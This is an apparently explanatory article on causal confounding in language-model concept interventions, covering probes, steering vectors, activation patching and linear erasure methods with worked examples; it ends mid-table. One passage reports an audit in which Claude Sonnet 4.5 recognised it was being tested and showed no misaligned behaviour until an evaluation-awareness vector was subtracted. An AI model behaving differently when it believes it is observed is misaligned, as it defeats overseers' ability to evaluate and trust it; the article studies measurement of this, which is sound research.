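# Causal confounding in concept interventions on language models

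## What is a concept intervention, and what is a confounder?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and uses them to compute which word is likely to come next. Researchers often want to know which properties of the text a prediction depends on. They call such a property a concept if people can name it, such as grammatical number, gender or topic. A concept intervention deletes or changes one concept by editing the model's internal numbers while it runs. If the output changes, researchers usually conclude that the concept caused the difference.

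That conclusion holds only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the output. Concepts are correlated in ordinary text, and a model trained on that text may store them in overlapping ways, so an edit aimed at one concept can alter another. Statisticians face a related problem with data they can observe but not control. They call a common cause of two things a confounder, and it makes the two correlated even if neither affects the other.

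### Tokens, activations and probes

A model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research, "uphold" is one token and "upholds" is two. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, walk through the calculation that follows. Each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary has a starting vector of 512 numbers, and six layers update these vectors in turn. A layer has two parts: attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector:

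new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation or a representation.

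In the sentence "The boy with the keys opens the door", the verb agrees with the singular "boy", although the plural "keys" is nearer. To give "opens" a higher probability than "open", the model has to use the number of "boy", which is several tokens back, so information about the subject has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb.

A linear probe tests whether an activation contains that information. Researchers collect activations for many singular and plural words, label them, and fit a linear classifier. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this for BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that fills in a masked word. Their probe is

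P(singular | r) = σ(θ·r + b)

where r is an activation of 768 numbers, θ is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The line along θ is a concept direction. Moving an activation along that line changes the probe's estimate, and moving it at right angles to the line does not. Probes of this kind recovered the number of nouns and of visible verbs almost perfectly at every layer of BERT.

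### Three ways to edit a run

Erasure deletes the concept. The simplest version takes the activation for "boy" and subtracts the part that lies along the concept direction:

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

The probe now gives the same answer for every noun. Other directions may still reveal number, so researchers can train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat the subtraction until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then finishes its run from r′. If its preference for "opens" depended on the erased information, it should lose that preference. The edit's effect also depends on its location. In BERT, Lasri and colleagues found that erasing number at the subject did damage only up to the eighth layer, and erasing it at the masked verb did damage only after the ninth, which suggests that the information had moved from the subject to the verb by then.

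In steering, the researcher instead adds a vector to r. They pick a direction v that points from singular to plural, multiply it by a chosen strength α, and replace r with r + αv while the model processes "The boy with the keys". A successful edit raises the probability of "open". A counterfactual intervention is similar, but it changes the encoded value of a concept to another value, here from singular to plural. It needs a definite end state, whereas steering needs only a direction and a strength. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) judge a counterfactual edit by whether a separate probe now predicts "plural" with certainty. After a perfect erasure, the same probe should give singular and plural equal probability.

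In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one sentence, such as "The boys with the keys", and saves the activation at "boys". The researcher then runs the model on "The boy with the keys", replaces the activation at "boy" with the saved one, and lets the run continue. The patch transfers every difference between the two activations. To make a narrower change, Solinsky and Pakhomov used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, and swapped one feature at a time. They measured how much of the gap between the model's verb preferences for the two sentences each swap closed. For sentences such as "The men in the park", swapping the strongest feature in the starting vectors of Gemma-2-2b, an open Google model, closed 47% of the gap towards the singular verb and 25% towards the plural. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8b, the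 figures were 33% and 67%. A single feature therefore has a large effect on the verb in both models, but much of the difference between singular and plural lies outside that feature.

### From reading a concept to removing it

Before concept interventions, researchers used probes, and for some years they took high probe accuracy as a sign that a concept mattered to the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) collected reasons to doubt this in *Amnesic Probing*. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had shown in 2019 that probes can score above chance on labels with no linguistic meaning, and other researchers had found linguistic properties in models whose task did not require them. A probe is a classifier trained separately from the model, so it can pick up information in an activation that no later layer uses.

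Amnesic probing was the first widely used way to test whether a model uses a property for a task. It is a kind of ablation test: if the model uses the property, removing it should make the model worse at the task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) restates the method as four checks: the activations must contain the property, performance must drop when the property is removed, the drop must be larger than when the same amount of random information is removed, and adding the property back must bring performance close to its original level.

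Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT. Before any edit, the model identified about 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the input in this version of the test included the word itself.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
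|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet erasing that information hardly affects word prediction, with accuracy falling by less than one point when the word was masked. Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Elazar and colleagues count syntactic dependency among the properties that matter for word prediction, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it looks. Erasing dependency removed nearly the whole activation, and removing as many directions at random did almost as much damage.

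When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase-boundary information from BERT's middle layers, masked-word prediction got somewhat worse. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries early and not need them at the end, so the phrase result doesn't show that BERT never uses them. The researchers also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, but they tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence by itself.

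Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a probe can be highly accurate even when steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. Conversely, editing a feature can change behaviour in a way that the feature doesn't normally contribute to. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70m that strongly promotes plural verbs when they set it by hand at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". In unedited runs, however, the feature followed the number of "dog", the noun inside the clause, and played no part in making the main verb agree with "man". They had to check when the model activates the feature in unedited runs to learn this, because the edit showed only what the feature can do to the output.

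### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure. For a probe, this is the association between activations and a concept, whereas for an edit it is the effect on the output of changing the activations. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with refusals. Suppose the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Those activations might cause the refusal, but it is equally possible that an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The prediction would be just as accurate in either case.

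In causal inference, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of an outcome Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)), which uses the do-operator, is the distribution that would result if somebody set X to x. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes this contrast as the difference between encountering a value and setting it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, use the example of ice cream and crime. The two can rise and fall together, but nobody expects a limit on ice cream sales to reduce crime. The usual explanation is hot weather, which would then be the confounder.

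A causal graph is a diagram of these assumptions, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph for the ice cream example is ice cream ← weather → crime. No arrow runs from ice cream to crime, but a path connects them through the weather. This is called a back-door path because it begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, ice cream.

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for text in *CausaLM*. In their example, a researcher wants to know how much positive adjectives affect a classifier that labels political articles as positive or negative in sentiment. Comparing the classifier's average output on articles with and without positive adjectives can give the wrong answer, because the choice of adjectives depends partly on whom the article is about. A liberal commentator writing about a conservative politician will choose adjectives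 that reflect those politics, and the politician also affects other parts of the article, such as its topics. The articles with positive adjectives are therefore largely about different people from the articles without them. Part of the difference in output may come from the names and topics, but the comparison attributes all of it to the adjectives. The same confounding can also make a classifier that responds only to adjectives look politically biased.

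Invented numbers show the size of the problem. Let half of the articles be about politician A and half about politician B.

| Politician | Articles with positive adjectives | Classified positive, with such adjectives | Classified positive, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% |

For either politician, positive adjectives raise the rate by 10 points. If we ignore which politician each article is about, the rate is 72% with positive adjectives and 38% without them, a difference of 34 points. Most of that difference arises because four in five of the articles with positive adjectives are about A, whom the classifier rates more favourably regardless of the adjectives.

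Back-door adjustment repairs the estimate by comparing like with like. In the form that Javidian and Valtorta give in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here X is the presence of positive adjectives, Y is the classifier's label, and z ranges over the politicians. The formula averages the politicians' rates of positive labels, weighting each politician by P(z), their share of all articles. This gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% with positive adjectives, and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% without them. The simple comparison is wrong because it instead weights each politician by P(z | X), their share of only the articles with positive adjectives or only those without.

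The difference between the two adjusted figures is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

In the example it is 10 points, less than a third of what the simple comparison suggested.

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives two conditions the adjustment variables must meet for the formula to work: none of them may be an effect of X, and together they must block every back-door path from X to Y. An article's overall tone would fail the first condition because adjectives help set the tone, so adjusting for it would hide part of their effect. The second condition is harder to meet. An author's opinion of a politician can affect both the adjectives and the other wording in an article. Authors may disagree about the same politician, so adjusting for the politician leaves that path open, and few datasets record authors' opinions. The data must also satisfy positivity,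 which means that every value of X must be possible at every value of z. If all articles about A used positive adjectives, there would be no other articles about A to compare them with.

An experiment avoids the adjustment by setting X directly. An editor could delete or replace the adjectives in each article. Swapping the politician while keeping the rest of the article is much harder, since the topics and the other people mentioned depend on who the article is about. This is one reason to edit activations instead of text, as Feder and colleagues do with a retrained text encoder.

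Such an edit can stand in for do(X) only if it changes the intended concept and leaves the others unchanged. Canby and colleagues call these requirements completeness and selectivity. In "The boy with the keys opens the door", a complete edit fully changes the subject's encoded number from singular to plural. A selective edit does this without changing the encoded number of "keys". That number is the control concept, meaning a correlated concept that the intervention should not affect. If it also changes, either noun may have caused a change in the verb.

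## How can a direct edit to a model's activations still be confounded?

Confounding through a back-door path requires an arrow into the supposed cause. Overwriting an activation removes that arrow because the earlier layers no longer determine the activation's value, so any change in the output must come from the edit. People trust randomised trials over surveys for the same reason. Language models are also unusually well suited to experiments, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit and keep everything else the same.

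The argument is correct, but what it protects is a claim about the activation. If A is the activation and a′ is the value that the researcher puts in its place, the experiment measures

P(Y | do(A = a′))

Researchers usually want to make a claim about a concept C, for instance that the number of the subject decides the form of the verb:

P(Y | do(C = c))

The two quantities agree only if a′ differs from the original activation in C and in nothing else that affects the output. A drug trial has the same problem if every capsule contains two drugs. Randomisation gives an unconfounded estimate of the capsule's effect, but it doesn't show which drug caused that effect.

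*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2022) warns that a naive concept intervention overlooks relevant confounders and "can thus mis-attribute the causal effect of the concept". Correlations between concepts can mislead researchers in three ways. They may learn a concept's direction from texts in which that concept is correlated with another. The edit may change several concepts at once, even if the direction is right. Researchers may also average the effect over inputs that differ in the other concept.

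### Directions learned from correlated examples

A common way to find a steering vector is to subtract one average from another:

v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

If the two sets of texts differ only in the concept, v isolates the concept's direction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that in practice they often also differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing. v may therefore contain any of these differences too.

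Suppose an activation has only two numbers, C and Z. C is 1 if a text is formal, Z is 1 if it is about law, and each is 0 otherwise. Half of the texts are formal. Of the formal texts, 90% are about law, compared with 10% of the informal texts. The output is the model's score for the word "plaintiff". It equals Z, and formality has no effect on it.

| Text | Activation (C, Z) | Share of texts | Output |
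|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about law | (1, 1) | 45% | 1 |
| Formal, not about law | (1, 0) | 5% | 0 |
| Informal, about law | (0, 1) | 5% | 1 |
| Informal, not about law | (0, 0) | 45% | 0 |

The mean activation is (1, 0.9) for formal texts and (0, 0.1) for informal ones, so the steering vector for formality is (1, 0.8). Adding it to any activation raises the output by 0.8, so a researcher would conclude that formality strongly promotes "plaintiff", although its true effect is zero.

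Comparing formal and informal texts within each value of Z removes the error. Among texts about law, the formal mean minus the informal mean is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). Among the other texts, it is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). The average of the two differences, weighted by P(Z), is also (1, 0), and adding this vector does not change the output. This is back-door adjustment with the steering vector in place of the outcome.

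The same reasoning works for activations of any length. Suppose that the model stores the two concepts additively:

h = h₀ + C·u + Z·w + noise

Here u is the direction along which C varies, w is the direction for Z, and the noise is unrelated to both. Subtracting the class means gives

v = u + δw, where δ = P(Z = 1 | C = 1) − P(Z = 1 | C = 0)

If the output is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, y = a·h, then adding v changes it by

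a·v = β_C + δβ_Z

where β_C = a·u is the effect of C and β_Z = a·w is the effect of Z. The error is therefore δβ_Z. It disappears if the concepts are uncorrelated or if Z has no effect on the output. In the example, β_C is 0, β_Z is 1 and δ is 0.8. With several correlated concepts there is one such term for each, so many weak correlations can add up to a large error.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it also explains the misleading result for the political articles in the previous section. The adjectives raised the rate of positive labels by 10 points, the choice of politician changed it by 40, and δ was 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The formula gives 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 34 points, the same figure as the simple comparison. They match because, for a linear output, a·v equals E[y | C = 1] − E[y | C = 0], which a researcher could have calculated from unedited runs. Steering with the full vector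 would then reproduce the confounded observational comparison. Real models are not linear, so the steered and observational figures will differ in practice, but nothing in the procedure makes the steered figure the better estimate of β_C.

Whether 0.8 counts as an error also depends on the causal graph. The example assumes that formality and being about law don't cause each other, and that both follow from the kind of document. Suppose instead that C marks a complaint about food poisoning in a restaurant review, and Z marks a negative tone that the complaint causes. Adding such a complaint to a review would then make its tone negative too, and the total effect of C on an output that depends on tone would be 0.8. Holding Z fixed would give the direct effect, which is zero. The table of shares could be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Feder and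 colleagues therefore use a causal graph to choose their control concepts.

### Why trained probes also pick up the other concept

Some researchers use the weights of a linear probe as the concept direction instead of a difference of means. If the activation gives C exactly, a probe needs nothing else. Real activations are noisier. Suppose that the first number is x = C + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and that the second number, z, still equals Z exactly. The best possible estimate of the log-odds that a text is formal is

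log-odds = (x − ½)/σ² + 4.39 (z − ½)

The first term is the evidence from the noisy signal for formality. The second comes from the correlation between topic and formality. A legal topic multiplies the odds that the text is formal by nine and any other topic divides them by nine, so the two cases differ by a factor of 81, whose natural logarithm is 4.39. A logistic probe has exactly this form, so with enough data it will learn these weights. A researcher may then steer along the probe's direction, far enough to raise the first number by one.

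| Noise σ | Probe's weight on x | Probe's weight on z | Resulting change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 4.39 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.39 | 1.10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 |

The correct answer is zero in every row. The difference of means gives 0.8 at every noise level, so the probe's direction is better when σ is below about 0.43 and worse above that. Using topic makes the probe a more accurate classifier, because topic is good evidence of formality in these texts. Giving the four kinds of text equal weight in training removes the correlation between topic and formality, and the probe's weight on z drops to zero.

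Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even without noise, when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. On linearly separable data, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin solution with long enough training.

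Suppose each text's activation has two coordinates, formality and topic, both centred at zero. Two formal texts lie at (0.5, 1) and (2, −1), and two informal texts lie at (−0.5, −1) and (−2, 1). A probe that uses only the formality coordinate classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 0.5. A probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) also classifies them correctly, with a margin of 1. This is the largest possible margin, so training for the largest margin selects the second probe. Steering along its direction moves the topic coordinate by 0.75 for every unit of formality.

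The proof requires the correlated feature to separate the examples nearest to the boundary, which are the hardest ones. The feature need not predict the concept elsewhere, as the other two points illustrate. High accuracy on the target concept is therefore no evidence that a probe's direction is free of the correlated feature.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strong a correlation between two concepts has to be before it affects probes. They generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and set the correlation by oversampling some combinations, such as positive sentences about science. They then trained probes on the activations of Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b and checked how closely each probe's output followed the true labels. The match held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and worsened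 beyond it. The correlation in the formality and law example is 0.8. The generated sentences are much simpler than ordinary text and vary in only four labelled ways, so the threshold may not carry over to other data.

### Edits that move several concepts at once

An edit to a model's activations can change more than the intended concept, even when the researcher has found the right direction. Activation patching is the clearest example, because it copies every difference between two activations. Steering changes the activation along only one direction, but later layers respond to the whole edited activation, so they may respond to more than the intended change.

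Suppose formality adds a little to the signal that a later layer uses for legal topics. Moving one unit along u raises that signal by 0.2, and the signal has no effect below 0.5. In unedited runs, formality alone never raises the signal that far. With α = 5, the edit raises it by 1.0, and the score for "plaintiff" goes up. The direction is correct and the edit caused the increase, but formality never has this effect in unedited runs.

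Joshi and colleagues point out that patching and steering also change how the rest of the network processes the edited variable, so the result may depend on the patch's source, its strength and how it was inserted. Strong edits are common. Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their largest value in the training data and found that steering one feature often affected several unrelated concepts, even when those concepts were almost uncorrelated in the data. Balanced data alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will affect only the intended concept.

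### Effects averaged over different inputs

Suppose the edit is perfect, meaning that it changes C, leaves Z alone and has a natural strength, and that formality matters only in texts about law, so the output is C × Z. Setting C from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 1 in legal texts and does not change it in other texts.

The average effect depends on which texts the researcher edits. If they make informal texts formal, the average effect is 0.1, because only one in ten of those texts is about law. If they remove formality from formal texts, the output falls by an average of 0.9, because nine in ten of those are about law. The average treatment effect over all texts is 0.5. All three numbers are correct for the same model and concept.

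Statisticians call Z an effect modifier here because it changes the size of the effect without biasing the estimate for any single text. The error is to report one of the averages as the effect of formality. A team that steers informal texts and a team that erases formality from formal ones would get estimates that differ by a factor of nine. They might attribute the difference to their methods, when the cause is the mix of topics in their test sets. Opposite effects can also cancel. If formality raised the score in legal texts and lowered it equally in others, the average over all texts would be zero, and the researcher might conclude that the model ignores formality.

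Reporting the effect separately for each value of Z solves this if the researcher knows what Z is and has enough texts of each kind. In the example, only 5% of texts are informal and about law, so 1,000 texts would contain about 50 of them. Correcting the steering vector by comparing texts within each value of Z depends on the same small groups.

### What the evidence can identify

Joshi and colleagues put these problems in a common framework. They ask researchers to state the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, and then check whether it is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence rules out all other values. If several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the study has shown only that the right one is among them.

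They sort estimands by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their example is again the refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A classifier can predict refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal on the tested prompts |
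| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered harmfully, what change to the activation would have made it refuse? | This edit would have led to refusal in this run |

Evidence from one rung of Pearl's causal ladder doesn't support claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues argue that most of the field's counterfactual-sounding claims rest on evidence from the second rung, which includes erasure, steering and patching. Answering a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense requires inferring the hidden factors behind one observed run, making the change, and recomputing the outcome with those factors held fixed. This takes a model of how the variables depend on each other, which Joshi and colleagues think patching alone doesn't supply.

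The objection is weaker for activations than for concepts. Once the prompt and any random choices are fixed, the network's code determines what the output would have been with a different activation, and a researcher can compute it by running the network again. For a concept such as formality, the researcher has to assume which other properties of a text would have stayed the same had it been formal, because no code determines them.

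In one case study, a steering experiment establishes that the distribution of outputs changes with the strength α of a steering vector v. Researchers usually go further and conclude that the model represents honesty, or has a variable for refusal, and that v is the direction for that concept. Joshi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this conclusion: v may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the edit may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't use in normal runs. The evidence would be more convincing if the edit also worked on different kinds of text, affected only the target concept, and combined with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

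In the two-number example, the output equals Z, so adding (1, 0.8), (0, 0.8) or (−3, 0.8) has the same effect on it. The first vector makes the text more formal, the second leaves its formality unchanged and the third makes it much less formal, but testing this output alone can't tell them apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument for real models. Their activations can move in many directions without visibly changing the output, and adding any of these directions to a working steering vector gives another working vector. Measuring more outputs narrows the choice. For example, also scoring the text for formality would distinguish the three vectors.

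Extra measurements of this kind don't help if two concepts always change together in the data. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, every change of sentiment in the training pairs comes with a change of topic. A method may then recover a direction for the combination, but the data provide no basis for dividing it into two. Similarly, a direction labelled "honesty" could equally be labelled "formality" if the honest examples are also the formal ones. In the formula, δ is then 1 and v = u + w. The groups (1, 0) and (0, 1) are empty, so positivity fails. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough in theory to separate them. Without such examples, a researcher has to rely on assumptions.

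Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung its wording suggests, counting "encodes" as counterfactual and "predicts" as associational. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above the rung of their evidence, most of them by one rung. The share falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. Language models coded the claims under human supervision and agreed only moderately on the rung of a claim. The figures measure wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading them as a verdict on the findings.

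### Does a useful control have to be a causal variable?

Many people who steer models only want to change how the model behaves and don't care what it represents. For them, a vector works if it produces the behavior they want. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, defends this attitude. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and proposed judging methods by how well they work on well-chosen practical tasks.

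Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tested the model for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers built a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough, because the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model.

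This reply is convincing for some purposes. The vector (1, 0.8) is a good tool for making a model write "plaintiff" more often, whatever its label. The label matters when someone uses the vector for a new purpose, such as making recipes more formal, and gets legal vocabulary in the recipes. Joshi and colleagues answer the pragmatic view similarly, arguing that success on a practical task supports conclusions beyond that task only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which fail when the kind of text changes. Google DeepMind had expected such probes to generalise better than ordinary ones, but reports that this was mostly false.

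The audit's conclusion is about a concept, evaluation awareness, so its 8% figure is informative only if it describes what the model does when it doesn't recognise a test. If the vector also contained something related to misaligned behaviour, subtracting the vector could have produced the misconduct directly, and the model might never behave that way in real use. Using a single pair of prompts can't rule this out, because every difference between the two prompts goes into the vector. Google DeepMind raises the possibility in a footnote, calls it an important confounder to check for, and doubts that it explains this result. One way to check would be to subtract the same vector in conversations that the model already takes to be real. A similar rise in misconduct there would suggest that the vector contains more than evaluation awareness.

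## Why does erasing one concept also damage others?

Erasing one concept can damage others, just as a steering vector can carry a second concept along with the intended one. Researchers can train a new probe on the edited activations to confirm that the target concept is gone, but this checks only the target. In the example of formal and legal texts, formality has no effect on the score for "plaintiff", so erasing formality should leave that score unchanged. All the standard linear methods change it, and any method that erases every linear trace of formality provably must also change it.

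### Three linear methods

The amnesic probing results for BERT rely on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). Each pass trains a linear classifier for the concept and subtracts the part of every activation that lies along the classifier's weights. This leaves the activations in the classifier's nullspace, where its weights assign them zero. The passes repeat until no new linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. One pass is rarely enough, because many directions each carry some information about the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that leaned male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 passes. A small neural network still reached 85% after the edit, because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

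In the two-number example, a maximum-margin classifier for formality needs only the first number, C, so the first pass deletes C. The second number, Z, represents whether the text is about law. Z still predicts formality with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the second pass deletes Z as well. Nothing is left of the activation, so the score for "plaintiff" is the same for every text. A researcher seeing this would conclude that the model relies heavily on formality.

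Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection as a replacement for INLP in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For a concept with two values, it needs only one pass, which makes the same subtraction along the difference between the two class means. Researchers also use this difference as a steering vector. After the subtraction, the two classes have the same mean. In the paper's gender experiments, INLP needed 10 to 15 passes to do what mean projection did in one. INLP did better on some tests of word similarity and bias, but mean projection caught up once the researchers added random projections. This suggests that INLP's extra passes act much like random deletions. However, a few extreme activations can distort the class means that mean projection relies on.

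Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from the same requirement, equal class means, and look for the edit that meets it while moving the activations as little as possible on average. The solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), has a closed formula and needs no training loop:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. It equals (Σ_hh^½)⁺, where Σ_hh is the covariance matrix of the activations and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, which are the columns of WΣ_hC, where Σ_hC holds the covariances between the activations and the concept labels. From right to left in the formula, LEACE centres the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the concept,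 undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from the original activation.

In the example, the covariances of C and Z with formality are 0.25 and 0.20, so each unit of C goes with 0.8 units of Z. Since C is itself one of the activation's two numbers, the formula reduces to subtracting what C predicts. With both numbers centred at zero, the activation (C, Z) becomes (0, Z − 0.8C). Centred C is +0.5 for formal texts and −0.5 for informal ones, so the score for "plaintiff" falls by 0.4 on every formal text and rises by 0.4 on every informal one. The table gives the score after each method, which edits the centred activations and then adds the mean back.

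| Text | Share of texts | Original score | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, about law | 45% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| Formal, not about law | 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| Informal, about law | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Informal, not about law | 45% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.4 |

### What perfect linear erasure guarantees

Belrose and colleagues call an erasure perfect if no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, as the usual losses for training probes are. They prove that this is equivalent to every class having the same mean activation, and to every coordinate of the activations having zero covariance with the concept's labels.

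Perfect linear erasure damages other concepts because it gives the classes the same mean activation. Any output that is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, y = a·h, must then also have the same mean in each class. Before the edit, the mean outputs differed by β_C + δβ_Z, the quantity that also contaminated the steering vector. Erasure removes this whole difference, including the part δβ_Z that belongs to the other concept. In the table, the average score is 0.9 for formal texts and 0.1 for informal ones before the edit, and 0.5 for both after each of the three methods. Formality doesn't cause texts to be about law in this example, so the entire change is error. A better algorithm can spread the change differently over individual texts, but it can't avoid the change, because removing all linear trace of a concept alters anything linearly readable that correlates with it.

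LEACE's guarantee is also limited to convex losses, which don't include accuracy. A logistic probe trained on the edited activations gives every text a 50% chance of being formal, so the researcher would call the erasure complete. But guessing "formal" whenever the edited score is above 0.5 is right for 90% of texts, because topic can still be read from the edited activations and predicts formality with 90% accuracy.

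Erasing a concept across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that it is erased within each part. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among the nurses. LEACE creates this kind of problem in the example. Formal and informal legal texts both scored 1 before the edit, but now the formal texts score 0.6 and the informal ones 1.4. The score used to depend only on topic, but now anyone who knows a text's topic can use the score to tell whether it is formal.

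With real data the damage can be small. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Two points of accuracy are a small loss for someone who wants a fairer classifier. But to estimate a causal effect, a researcher also has to know how much of any change in the output came from gender and how much came from the features correlated with it.

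### When a probe chooses what to remove

Trained probes add errors that correlation alone doesn't make unavoidable. Kumar and colleagues followed their proof that probes use correlated features with theorems about what happens when a removal method relies on such a probe. Take the maximum-margin probe from the previous section, with a weight of 0.8 on formality F and 0.6 on topic T. The first pass of INLP deletes that direction, which changes the topic coordinate to

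T′ = T − 0.6(0.8F + 0.6T) = 0.64T − 0.48F

An output that depended only on topic now depends on formality too. For a legal text with T = 1 and F = 2, the coordinate changes from 1 to −0.32, so the model would treat it as a text about something else. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and prove that later passes can't reverse it. Each further pass shortens the activations, and enough passes can reduce them all to zero.

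A similar result has been proved for adversarial removal, in which a network learns its main task while also learning to stop a second classifier from predicting the concept. Under the proof's assumptions, some network that still uses the concept leaves the second classifier no more accurate than a clean network, which doesn't use the concept, would. It also separates the main task's classes by a wider margin. Under further assumptions, this network scores better on the training objective than the clean one. The second classifier's failure therefore doesn't prove that the concept has been removed.

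The theorems assume a frozen representation in which the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "nobody" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
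| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

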